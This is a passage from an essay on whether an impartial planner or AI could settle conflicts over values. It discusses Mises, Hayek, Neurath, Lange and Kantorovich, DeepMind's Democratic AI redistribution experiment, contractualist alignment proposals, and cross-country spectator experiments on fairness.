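Mises had two replies. The first was that markets serve minorities better than elections do. A voter on the losing side gets nothing, but publishers print poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make bread for people on special diets. This is a good point about variety, but a wider choice of goods doesn't help people who can't afford them.

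Mises's second reply was that consumers had given the rich their extra votes. He held that Henry Ford was richer than other people because Ford had served his customers better. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5479* (2026) quotes this passage under the claim that "The market is a democracy." Mises added that the wealthy keep their fortunes only by continuing to serve consumers well.

He limited this claim to a "pure market economy", which excludes fortunes from conquest or political favour. Even there, the customers who made Ford rich did not have equal amounts to spend, so the earlier vote was also unequal. The claim also does nothing for a sick child who has never had the chance to serve a customer.

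Hayek compared the market to a game of skill and luck, and wrote that a man can lose his livelihood to a new invention through no fault of his own. He defended the results without claiming that people deserve them; his argument was that nobody chooses them. A thing is too expensive for someone because other people need the same resources, not because an official disapproves of his aims. If one seller refuses him, he can try another, whereas a planner who controls everything is the only seller.

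This argument is a serious reason to fear a single planner, even a well-meaning one. It is less persuasive as a claim that markets are neutral between values. No official sets the price of the medicine, but legislators decide what people may own, inherit and keep after tax.

Hayek partly accepted this. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he accepts that the state may guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy and able to work, and may help organise insurance against sickness and accidents. He also thought the only serious argument left for planning was that it would distribute wealth more justly, though he expected the attempt to cause more oppression than it removed.

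A guaranteed minimum requires people to agree on far fewer questions than a plan for the whole economy would. But Hayek admitted there were "difficult questions" about how high to set it, and no one can answer them using prices or local knowledge. People who will never need the minimum may still disagree about how much others are owed.

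## The case that the conflict stays and needs a fair procedure

Hayek thought that people who cannot agree on a ranking of everything they need should not try to plan a whole economy. Otto Neurath also denied that anyone could calculate such a ranking, but he still favored planning a whole economy. He thought experts could draw up a few complete plans and the public's representatives could choose among them. This choice would be political, with no right answer for an expert or a machine to work out.

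### Neurath's farmers

A 1925 essay in Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004) begins with a farmer who lives alone. He can spend his spare time growing more grain or draining a swamp that breeds malaria. If he grows the grain, he will eat better but be ill more often. He has no common unit for comparing food with illness, but he can imagine both lives and decide which he prefers. Like Mises, Neurath thought that people could rank such things but not measure them.

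It gets harder with two farmers, A and B. Suppose everyone agrees on how to rank the four lives that two plans would produce, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Neurath's two cases then look like this:

| | Farmer A | Farmer B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, plan I | 4 | 2 |
| Case 1, plan II | 1 | 3 |
| Case 2, plan I | 4 | 1 |
| Case 2, plan II | 2 | 3 |

In case 1 Neurath preferred plan I. Its better-off farmer does better than plan II's (4 against 3), and its worse-off farmer does too (2 against 1). In case 2, plan I produces both the best life and the worst. The ranks add up to 5 for each plan, but the sums mean nothing because the numbers only record an order. Neurath concluded that no calculation could settle such a case. Even his verdict on case 1 assumes that it doesn't matter which farmer gets which life, and farmer B, who is worse off under plan I, might object.

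A plan for a whole society would list homes, food, schooling, working hours, leisure and illness, each in its own unit. Two plans could produce almost the same things but distribute them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, a supplement to its entry on Neurath, quotes his example of a country that can either burn more coal or make people work harder. People who expect water power or solar heat to replace coal will burn it freely, while those who fear that later generations will freeze will save it. A perfect forecast would settle that disagreement, but people would still have to decide how much harder to work now to keep later generations warm.

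Neurath also pointed out that Mises had condemned the Dutch East India Company for destroying coffee to keep the price up, because this reduced welfare. But it raised the company's profits, so Mises must have been judging it by some standard other than money. This is a fair objection to money as a full measure of welfare, though Mises had conceded as much about the waterfall. He wanted prices mainly to find good plans among an enormous number of possible ones. A parliament can compare three plans, but it can't tell whether the experts have missed a fourth that is better in every respect. A computer might find the fourth, a use for machines in Neurath's procedure that he could not have foreseen. Whoever picks the three plans would still have considerable power over the result.

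The philosopher John O'Neill has defended Neurath since the 1990s. In his reading, Mises and Lange both assumed that rational choice needs a common unit of calculation, and Neurath was right to reject this. In *Logical Empiricism as Critical Theory*, O'Neill and Uebel (2008) stress that Neurath had a broad view of welfare. He compared the standard of living to a person's health, which has many dimensions, and he thought that being bullied or humiliated could matter more than a change in food or shelter. If that is right, people who can't say how much bread would make up for a humiliation are not being irrational, and a programmer who needs an exchange rate between the two would have to invent one.

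The English socialist G.D.H. Cole wrote to Neurath in 1945 that people must already have some standard of value to call one plan better than another. Neurath replied that a planner could report that one group's happiness would rise and another's would fall. O'Neill and Uebel doubt that this is enough, because somebody has to decide what counts as happiness, and words like "humiliation" describe and judge at the same time. Leaving such words out loses information. When Indian officials replaced "poverty" and "unemployed" with "weaker section" of the population, the economist Amartya Sen objected that these people did most of the heavy work. The public would therefore need to be able to challenge how experts describe the plans, as well as choose between the plans.

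### Democracy for the ends, machines for the means

Many advocates of planning today propose that people vote on what the economy should achieve and computers work out how to achieve it. This is attractive because it leaves conflicts of value to voters and gives computers only the questions that have a correct answer. In *Freedom, State, and Market*, Hebenton and Martin O'Neill (2024) make a case for the democratic half of this proposal, arguing that citizens should deliberate over large investment decisions because these shape jobs, inequality and the environment for everyone. They would leave much of the rest to markets.

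Economists worked out versions of the other half decades ago. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, describe one by the French economist Edmond Malinvaud:

1. A planning board announces trial prices.
2. Each firm reports the production plan that would be worth most at those prices.
3. The board uses the replies to build up a picture of what each firm can do, and calculates the plan that scores highest on its objective function.
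4. It announces new prices based on that plan, and the firms reply again.

The score never falls from one round to the next and approaches the best possible if certain conditions hold. For example, firms must not become more efficient as they grow, and managers must tell the truth. The board must also know its objective function before it starts. Malinvaud said he would not consider the problems of "defining the collective choices to be made".

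Albert and Hahnel consider where the function might come from. A leader such as Stalin or Mao could hand it to the planners. Or the planners could give people money to spend in shops and treat the resulting prices as a measure of how much each good matters. A plan built on those prices would be Pareto efficient however the planners had divided the money, so they would have to decide who got how much before they could learn what "society" wanted.

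The main objection to having voters choose the ends and a machine choose the means is that people learn what they want by seeing what they would have to give up for it, so they cannot settle the ends first. Voters might ask for both a shorter working week and a warm home for everyone, and discover which matters more to them only when they learn that they can't have both. The means also affect people's lives. If voters tell a machine to heat every home as cheaply as possible, it may put the miners on permanent night shifts. Nobody voted for that, and whether it is acceptable is a question of values.

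Neurath's complete plans are a partial answer, since each would show the warm homes and the night shifts together. Planners could go further and repeat the vote. The computer would show how much housing a shorter week would sacrifice, voters would amend their aims, and the computer would calculate again. Voters would learn about their own priorities from these rounds, much as the board learns about the firms in Malinvaud's. Fast computers could do the calculations quickly, but each round would still take up voters' time.

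Albert and Hahnel wanted to do without the central board's objective function. In their scheme, participatory economics, workers' councils propose what they will make and consumers' councils propose what they want to use. A facilitation board raises the estimated price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. Everyone then revises their proposals, and the rounds continue until the proposals fit together. People discover their aims and the costs at the same time, which is a good reply to the objection. But the scheme also needs a rule for how much each person may consume. Albert and Hahnel base it mainly on effort, with allowances for need. Someone who thinks people should be paid for what they achieve would object to this rule from the start.

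### Agreeing on rules instead of outcomes

Neurath wrote that a planned society "has to be conceived as a single individual". But the farmer who drains the swamp gives up his own grain for his own health, whereas when a society drains one, some people may go hungry so that others escape malaria. Neurath generally meant his schemes to be democratic, but in the 1925 essay he allowed that a parliament, a body with dictatorial powers or some other body might choose the plan.

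A dictator can end an argument about plans as surely as a vote can. Anyone who says that a fair procedure *settles* a value conflict must therefore show that the losers have a reason to accept the result other than fear of the consequences of resisting.

The American economist James Buchanan argued from the 1950s onwards that only individuals choose, and that economists go wrong when they treat society as one large person with its own preferences. So he was untroubled by Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. He thought people who disagree about outcomes might still agree on the rules for reaching them, because a rule will govern many future decisions and nobody knows in advance which of these they will lose.

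In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out what rule such people would choose. Let *n* be the number of people who must agree before the group can act. Each person then faces two expected costs:

total cost = E(n) + D(n)

E is the harm a person can expect from decisions that others make against his wishes. It falls as *n* rises, and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because he can then refuse. D is the time and trouble of reaching agreement, which rises with *n*. The best rule has the lowest total of E and D, and there is no general reason for that to be a bare majority. People would want a higher threshold for decisions that could ruin them. Someone who loses under such a rule has a reason to accept the result, because he would have chosen the rule himself and can expect to gain from it over time.

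Before a pandemic, people could agree on who will decide about vaccines, since nobody yet knows whether the disease will mostly kill the old or the young. But people are less uncertain about their values than about their interests. A citizen who wants to save the most lives rather than the most years of life will want that whatever her age, and she may already know that most of her neighbours disagree. She could still accept a majority vote if she expects to win other disputes that matter to her. A member of a small, permanent minority has much less reason to accept one, and someone who dies for lack of a dose cannot benefit from winning later votes. Requiring everyone to agree on the rules would also let people who do well under the existing rules block any change.

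### A redistribution rule that won votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had an AI design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for. They put players into groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a "referee" shared it out. The coins counted towards a real cash bonus.

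People voted between the AI's rule and each of three others named after theories of justice. Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 8, while the others have 4 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 20 coins to 32, and the three rules divide it as follows. The last column gives the share of votes for the AI's rule against each of them across all groups.

| Rival rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
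|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 8.0 | 8.0 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian: by coins put in | 12.8 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian: by fraction of own coins put in | 6.7 | 8.4 | 54.5% |

Each of the three rules had a weakness. Under equal shares, a player got back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so people contributed less and less as the game went on. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but left the poorer players far behind. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example gets back less than he put in, and in the experiment rich players' contributions did not grow, which left less for everyone.

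To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to find a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. They tested it on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, since it mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they put in. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half, which gave the rich player a strong reason to contribute.

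Real players then tried two rules in turn, for ten rounds each, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule also beat human referees, with 63.3% of the votes, though the researchers had trained the referees for about an hour and paid them £2 per vote won. The researchers had trained another AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this AI learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, who formed the majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the original AI's rule.

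The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular compromise that people had not thought of, but it provides less evidence about the players who voted against that compromise. When the alternative was the liberal egalitarian rule, 45.5% of voters chose it over the AI's rule. In the most unequal groups the AI's rule got only 47.4% of the vote, which was not reliably different from the alternative's share. Koster and colleagues did not ask whether the losers accepted the result. A lottery weighted by the votes picked the rule for the final rounds, so in a group that split three to one, the lone voter still had a 25% chance of getting his way. This removed any reason to vote tactically, but it also made losing the vote easier to bear than in an ordinary election. Because people were voting about their own money, the vote counts can't separate a conflict of values from a conflict of interest.

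Koster and colleagues chose the number of votes as their objective, although they say that their method relieves researchers of choosing one. That objective counts every vote equally, however much the voter stands to lose. They recognise the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, but somebody would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. They also deny that their results support "AI government", and want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policies.

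### Reasons the losers could accept

Some recent work on alignment looks for reasons that people could give one another instead of counting their preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them, which people could argue about. The list records that one group ranks free speech above the moderation of harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, but not that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity. The paper also proposes aligning companies, markets and governments with people's values at the same time as the AI, because it argues that aligning an AI with the company that runs it is not enough. A user may want meaningful contact with friends, but the company measures daily active users and its investors look at quarterly revenue.

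One of their tools is *contractualism*, the view that a rule is right if people could justify it to everyone it affects. An AI might simulate a negotiation between those people, or ask what would happen if everybody followed the rule. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. That rule is hard to justify to the people it punishes. The same test would rule out the crooked official's Pareto efficient list, because he could not give people outside his home town a reason to accept it. The test helps less when the old and the young both have reasonable objections to coming last. A simulated agreement also gives the loser less reason to accept the result than a real agreement would, since she never agreed to it.

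In their proposals on government, Edelman and colleagues consider a company whose AI can get permits for a huge building project before the people the project would displace have time to object. They suggest that AI representatives could negotiate for those people straight away, based on what those people are known to value. They list as an open question how such representatives could stay democratically legitimate while acting too fast for people to supervise them.

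Edelman and colleagues do have some evidence about how people react when their values don't win, from an earlier study that several of them worked on. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of Americans about hard cases, such as what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked them what they would pay attention to when deciding. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up talking about giving the girl a chance to consult mentors she trusts. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in each situation, and the researchers combined these judgments to find the winning values. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of participants agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

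That is a high figure for such a divisive subject, and it suggests that people may accept losing more readily after someone has asked for their reasons. But the method deliberately excludes slogans and instructions such as "follow Biblical teachings" on the grounds that they are ideological rather than real values. A believer who treats scripture as the final authority could reply that the interviewer had removed her actual value before values were compared. The participants were also judging advice to a stranger, so none of them had to give up a vaccine dose or a hospital place because their value lost.

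## Would people with no self-interest still disagree?

The Americans who told a chatbot how to advise the Christian girl had nothing to gain from her decision, but they still favoured different values. However, advice is not a scarce good, and the case for an impartial planner concerns scarce goods. It assumes that most disputes over their allocation come from self-interest or ignorance. That assumption would be doubtful if people who knew the facts and wanted nothing for themselves still disagreed about who should get what.

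### Three children and a flute

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no other toys. Carla spent months making the flute. None of them disputes these facts.

The children have a conflict of interest, since each wants the flute. But suppose three adults who don't know the children and have no use for a flute must decide who gets it. The first thinks things should go where they will give the most enjoyment, and chooses Anne. The second wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and chooses Bob. The third thinks people are entitled to what they make, and chooses Carla. Sen expected utilitarians, economic egalitarians and libertarians to divide roughly this way, each finding the answer obvious. He attributed the disagreement to their principles, since nobody doubts that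 the flute would benefit whichever child got it.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel writes in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* that political opponents disagree about what is good and bad in human life, and about what kind of equal consideration people owe each other. Asking them to be more impartial may not help, because they disagree about what impartiality requires.

More information about the children wouldn't necessarily make the three adults agree. If they learned that Anne had a piano at home and that Bob was desperately lonely, the first adult might switch from Anne to Bob. But the third adult chose Carla because he thinks the flute is entirely hers, so facts about happiness give him no reason to change his mind. Having the children take turns would be a sensible compromise, but it would give Carla only a third of what he thinks is hers.

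The flute example shows that people could hold any of these principles without a personal stake, but it can't show how many people do, or whether they would still hold them after thinking longer.

### A society of angels

James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, wrote that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argued that he was wrong. Kavka's angels are morally perfect, but they don't know everything and they don't all share one moral theory. He found several ways in which they could come into conflict. Applied to the vaccine, they look like this:

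| Source of conflict | Example | Would knowing all the facts end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about facts | Which age group spreads the disease most | Yes |
| Beliefs biased by motives | A doctor who loves her town looks only for evidence that it is badly hit | Yes |
| Applying a shared principle to a case | Whether "the worst off" here are the oldest people or the sickest | Partly |
| The meaning of moral terms | Whether "need" means the risk of dying or the years of life at risk | No |
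| The scope of moral principles | Whether people abroad have an equal claim | No |
| Different moral principles | Whether to save the most lives or the most years of life | No |
| Legitimate interests | Two parents each want the last dose for their own child | No |

The conflict in the second row can arise without dishonesty. Kavka counted a belief as motivated even if it fitted all the evidence a person had, as long as her wishes had influenced which evidence she gathered. The conflict in the last row depends on self-interest in a broad sense, since a morally perfect parent may still put her own child first. A disinterested planner would remove that conflict, and a well-informed one would remove the first two. The others would remain unless there are moral facts that a planner could discover.

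Kavka also pointed to what John Rawls called the "burdens of judgment", the reasons sensible and honest people reach different conclusions. Evidence is often complex, and people who agree on what matters can still weigh it differently, partly because of their experience of life. Some of these disagreements come from gaps in knowledge, but differences in weighing may not.

Disagreement alone doesn't create a need for government, because angels who hated quarrels more than anything would always give way. Kavka doubted that a society of such angels would last, and adapted a model from the biologist Richard Dawkins to explain why. *Compromisers* give way in disputes, so *uncompromisers* win against them, and newcomers copy whoever succeeds. *Avengers* compromise too, but not with anyone who has refused to compromise with them. Over time either uncompromisers or avengers come to dominate. Angels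 of all three types can be morally perfect, because one who refuses to compromise may be defending something she sincerely thinks is more important than peace.

One objection is that the angels could promise to obey an arbitrator. Kavka replied that an angel who cared about something more than agreement or keeping promises would refuse to promise, or would break her promise when what she cared about was at risk. If somebody forced her to comply, the angels would in effect have a government.

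The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in a blog post, *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, that Kavka has to make several unlikely assumptions at once. Morality must permit the angels to fight over their disagreements, and must not require them to adopt a peaceful way of resolving them. Others must be entitled to stop the fighting, and creating a state must be the best way to do it. Brennan can imagine such a case, but only a bizarre one, in which a comic-book villain makes 95% of people believe that everyone else is a mass murderer. He thinks angels would normally recognise each other as angels and settle their disagreements without force. *Why not anarchism?*, which he wrote with Christopher Freiman, defends the same conclusion for large societies.

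Brennan has a point that angels would not need coercion, since it is hard to see why an angel would rather fight than draw lots. But his statement that they would overcome "blameless disagreements" implies that they would still disagree. If they drew lots for the last dose, nobody would have to guard the winner, but some of them would still think the wrong person had got it.

Madison also thought that if angels governed ordinary people, the government would need no controls. That is close to the hope for an impartial AI. Kavka intended to argue against Madison's claim in a book called *Governing Angels*, but he died in 1994 before finishing it.

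### Dividing other people's money

Economists have looked for this kind of disagreement in real people by asking them to divide money between two strangers. They call the person deciding a *spectator*, because she neither gains nor loses by her choice. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, roughly representative of adults in each country by age, gender and region. They matched each spectator with two workers who had done the same small task online. One worker was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, unless the spectator changed this. The researchers paid the workers whatever the spectator decided.

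Each spectator saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

- **Luck:** a lottery had decided which worker got the $6.
- **Merit:** the more productive worker had got the $6.
- **Cost:** a lottery had decided, but every dollar the spectator gave to the loser took two dollars from the winner. An equal split left them with $2 each instead of $3.

The researchers told the spectators where the inequality came from and what it would cost to reduce it, so any disagreement among them could not have come from different guesses about either. The spectators had no information about the workers' nationality, and they knew the workers would never find out who had been due to get the $6.

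To measure the inequality that a spectator chose, Almås and colleagues used a formula which, for two people, matches the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of income inequality:

inequality = (larger payment − smaller payment) ÷ total paid

Leaving one worker with everything scores 1, a split of $4 and $2 scores 0.33, and an equal split scores 0. Across the three versions, Americans chose an average of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. These are the results in more detail:

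| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally, luck version | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally, cost version | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Split equally, merit version | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| *Estimated fairness views* | | |
| Egalitarian: neither luck nor merit justifies inequality | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic: merit justifies it, luck does not | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian: both justify it | 29.4% | 13.8% |
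| Other | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers could not classify individuals and instead estimated the share of each type by comparing groups. They estimated the share of egalitarians as the proportion who split the money equally in the merit version, and the share of libertarians as the proportion who left the lottery winner with everything. The share of meritocrats was the proportion who favoured the more productive worker minus the proportion who favoured the lottery winner. "Libertarian" is a loose label, since some of those who left the money alone may just have been reluctant to interfere.

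The spectators agreed on some things. Fewer than 1% gave more to the worker who had started with nothing, and people in both countries accepted much more inequality when it reflected merit. But no single view of fairness had majority support in either country. When a lottery had decided who got the money, more than half of the Americans split it equally, and nearly three in ten let the winner keep all of it.

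Few of the spectators seem to have been maximising total welfare. Almås and colleagues reason that a utilitarian would ignore whether the $6 came from luck or merit, because an extra dollar does the same amount of good either way. She would split the money equally if redistributing it cost nothing, and less equally if doing so wasted money. The spectators did nearly the opposite, responding strongly to merit and hardly at all to cost. Hayek doubted that altruists would share one scale of values, and these results suggest that they don't all share the utilitarian one.

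Disagreement within each country partly followed politics. American conservatives chose an average inequality of 0.51 and other Americans 0.40, while Norwegian conservatives chose 0.32 and other Norwegians 0.19. So Norwegian conservatives chose less inequality than Americans who weren't conservative. In a follow-up study, about 70% of people in each country said their view of what is fair was moderately or very important to how they voted.

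### Sixty countries

Gallup, a polling company, then put a simpler version of the choice to about 65,000 people in 60 countries. Spectators could leave the $6 alone, split it equally or give the second worker a quarter of it. In the cost version, half of any money they moved was lost. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) presented draft results from this survey, and the finished study appeared in September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*

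On average, replacing luck with merit raised the inequality that people chose by 0.26, and adding a cost raised it by only 0.05. But countries differed so much over luck and merit that some changed places almost completely. This is how six of them ranked in the draft results, where 1 is the country that chose the least inequality and 60 the one that chose the most:

| Country | Luck version | Merit version |
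|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Countries next to each other in the ranking were often too close to separate, but a move of 40 places is hard to attribute to chance. Canadians readily shared a lottery winner's money but were much less willing to take money from the better worker. Bangladeshis distinguished less between the two cases. The two groups disagreed about which inequalities need correcting. If Bangladeshis had simply liked equality less than Canadians, they would have ranked below them in both versions.

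*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the disagreement between countries is largely about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, but many countries have substantial numbers of egalitarians and libertarians. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that the libertarian view was most common in China and India.

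Survey respondents also answered questions of fact about why the rich in their country were richer than the poor and whether higher taxes would make the rich work less. In the draft results, people who attributed inequality to luck, crime or family background wanted more redistribution than those who attributed it to hard work. These beliefs were uncorrelated with how people had divided the workers' money. A meritocrat who learned that most rich people in her country had inherited their wealth might start to favour taxing them. Better information could therefore narrow real disputes over taxation, even if nobody's idea of fairness changed. The experiments can't test the claim that *most* disputes come from self-interest or ignorance, because they don't count disputes in the world. But they do undermine the stronger claim that people who had the same facts and no stake in the outcome would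 agree.

### Could the spectators have been biased or badly informed?

Spectators with no money at stake can still favor principles that serve their own interests. In the American sample, people with more education chose more inequality, which Almås and colleagues say is consistent with a self-serving bias. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), a review of the wider evidence, reports that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic. A well-paid lawyer who believes she earned her salary has a reason to want merit rewarded everywhere, even between two strangers. This would be one of Kavka's motivated beliefs, which an impartial machine would not share.

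Class loyalty is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. In Norway, education made no difference to how much inequality people chose, but Norwegians still divided between the three fairness views. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes a later experiment that asked more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway about pay for two children who had done the same task. Only one child had received money, and the adults could even out the pay. Norwegians were far more inclined to do so than people in Shanghai, although the adults had no obvious class loyalty to either child.

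People may also disagree about whether luck exists, which is a question of fact. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who thinks that God or fate chose the lottery winner has a reason to let the winner keep the money that a Norwegian atheist lacks. If that explains some of the gap between Norway and China, the two groups disagree about how the world works as well as about what is fair, and a planner would struggle to settle the disagreement about how the world works by collecting more data.

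People's choices also depend on how researchers present the options. In *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game*, Telle and Tjøtta added an explicit option not to redistribute, without changing the possible divisions of the money. The share of spectators who left the money alone rose from 12.3% to 38.0%. So the percentages in these studies aren't fixed measures of how many libertarians a country has, and some people probably had no settled view. But differences in presentation can't easily explain why people in the same country who saw the same version chose differently.

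The spectators' task is also much simpler than running an economy. Fehr and Wu note in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* that such studies usually take people's ideas of fairness as given, although institutions and upbringing help form them. They add that most experiments involve two people, while taxes and benefits affect everyone's income at once. Someone who would split $6 equally between two workers may not want everyone in the country to earn the same. Real allocation therefore raises questions the spectators never had to answer, such as how much more a gain for the very poor should count than a gain for people on middle incomes.

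It is harder to test whether reflection would bring people together, as Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate their wishes requires. In *Preferences for redistributive justice*, Chanel, Luchini and colleagues (2025) had participants vote on how to redistribute earnings. The most widely supported principle was to compensate people for their social background and for unavoidable bad luck, but not for low effort or for gambles they chose to take. Participants voted for more redistribution when they knew how earnings were distributed and had seen a petition for equality of opportunity. Information and argument can therefore change votes, but more support for redistribution does not necessarily mean more agreement, and a one-sided petition is a poor test of where free discussion would lead. A better test would be to have an American who left the lottery winner with everything discuss the choice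 with a Norwegian who split the money, and see whether either changed their mind.

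## Can the planner's aim be calculated?

An American who lets a lottery winner keep everything and a Norwegian who splits the money would write different objective functions. If neither can persuade the other, an impartial planner has no agreed aim to adopt. Economists who designed planning systems in the twentieth century faced this problem because their equations could not be solved until someone specified the aim. Some took it from what people bought, some argued over which aim was scientific, and one asked politicians.

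### Lange's planning board

By the 1930s economists had shown that the right prices for a socialist economy were, in principle, the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. Lange (1936) replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* that nobody would have to, because a public board could find the prices by trial and error.

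In his model the state owns the land, factories and machines, while people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like. The central planning board, which sets the prices of capital goods, works as follows:

1. The board posts a price for every material and machine. The first prices can be guesses.
2. The managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed and follow two rules. They must use the cheapest combination of inputs, and they must produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
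3. If firms order more steel than there is, the board raises its price. If steel piles up in the warehouses, the board lowers it.
4. The managers recalculate, and the board keeps adjusting until the shortages and surpluses disappear.

Suppose a loaf sells for $2 and the next one would cost $1.80 in flour, fuel and labour. The manager of a state bakery bakes it, and keeps baking until another loaf would cost $2. If the board then raises the price of flour, he reaches that point sooner and leaves more flour for others. Friedman points out in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy* that a private firm would choose the same output under perfect competition, where no firm is big enough to influence prices.

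The managers' rules do not specify what the economy is for. That aim is set by the values placed on final goods, and Lange described two ways of choosing those values. In the version he preferred, consumers' choices guide production. If people buy more beer, its price rises and breweries make more. In the other version, the board uses its own scale of preferences. If its members think milk matters more than beer, they give milk a higher value, and managers following the same two rules produce more of it. Lange thought this second system would work but rejected it as undemocratic.

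Trial and error therefore works equally well for a nation of beer drinkers and a board of teetotallers. Although it can correct a shortage of barley, it can't determine whether beer is a good use of barley. Lange chose between the two versions on political grounds, and he could not have made that choice by calculation.

The consumer-led version still leaves the board with two large decisions, although it seems to spare the board from ranking anything. One is how to divide the *social dividend*, the earnings from publicly owned land and capital that people receive in addition to wages. The board has to decide this before it can learn anything from people's spending.

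The other decision is how much steel to put into machines that will be useful only in later years. The board could pay interest to people who postpone their spending, and use the amount they save as a guide. But people not yet born can't save or spend, so somebody has to decide how much they should count. Albert and Hahnel note that participants in the older debate about central planning assumed the board would know the "social welfare function", a formula that ranks outcomes for society as a whole.

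### The computer and the market

Hayek criticised Lange's model in 1940, and Lange promised to reply that autumn. The reply took a quarter of a century, according to Kowalik (1987) in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*. In 1945 Lange also declined to revise his study for a second edition, because it was too far from what he then believed. Kowalik attributes this to Lange's move towards a mixed economy of public and private firms with a full market.

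Lange finally answered Hayek in a 1967 essay, "The Computer and the Market". He wrote that if he were rewriting his study, he would reply to Hayek and Robbins, "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now regarded the market as a pre-electronic computing device that solves the same equations through a slow social process.

Lange thought the computer had advantages over the market. Markets overshoot and fluctuate, as in business cycles, and may never settle down, whereas engineers can design a computer whose calculations will. Every change in a market price also makes some people richer and others poorer, which can turn people against the process. A computer can try out prices without changing anyone's income. This is a real gain, though the final prices would still leave some people better off than others.

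He wanted to keep the market. Some economic problems were too complex for any computer of his day, and socialist countries already sold consumer goods in shops. Planners could use a computer to forecast what people would buy, but they would have to check the forecast against actual sales.

Lange saw a deeper limitation in using markets to guide long-term investment. Present prices reflect present wants, which investment can change. In his example, people start to want television sets because someone has created a television industry. The consumer-led version of his earlier model doesn't help much here. If planners can build either a television industry or a network of concert halls, and people will come to love whichever they get, the planners can't use present spending to decide which to build.

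For such decisions Lange recommended mathematical programming. The planners first choose an objective function to maximize, such as the increase in national income over a certain period. The computer then finds the best plan and calculates *shadow prices*, which measure how much the objective function would rise with one more unit of each scarce resource. Lange does not explain how to choose the objective function, except to say that long-term investment should rest on a judgment of economic policy. His example is disputable because the plan with the fastest growth might also require the longest working week.

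### Kantorovich's "objective" prices

Soviet planners could have had shadow prices decades earlier. In 1937, engineers from the Plywood Trust took a problem to the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich (Gardner, 1990, *L. V. Kantorovich*). They had eight machines for peeling five kinds of wood, and each machine was better at some kinds than others. They wanted as much peeled wood as possible, in the proportions 10:12:28:36:14.

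Kantorovich's solution was an early form of *linear programming*, a method for finding the best plan when the score and the constraints are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. He discovered that the best plan always comes with a set of multipliers that work like prices, although his problem did not involve money. Under the best plan, each machine does only the work that is worth most at those prices.

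Gardner calls the plywood problem "value free", but adds that "presumably some value idea lies behind" the proportions. The engineers could ignore that idea because someone else had already decided what the country needed. Planners of a whole economy have to decide that themselves.

A small invented economy makes the difficulty visible. It produces medicine (M) and heating (H) from 100 units of labour and 100 units of steel. A unit of medicine takes two units of labour and one of steel, while a unit of heating takes one of labour and two of steel. The planner's problem is:

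maximise (weight of medicine × M) + (weight of heating × H)

subject to: 2M + H ≤ 100 (labour)

and: M + 2H ≤ 100 (steel)

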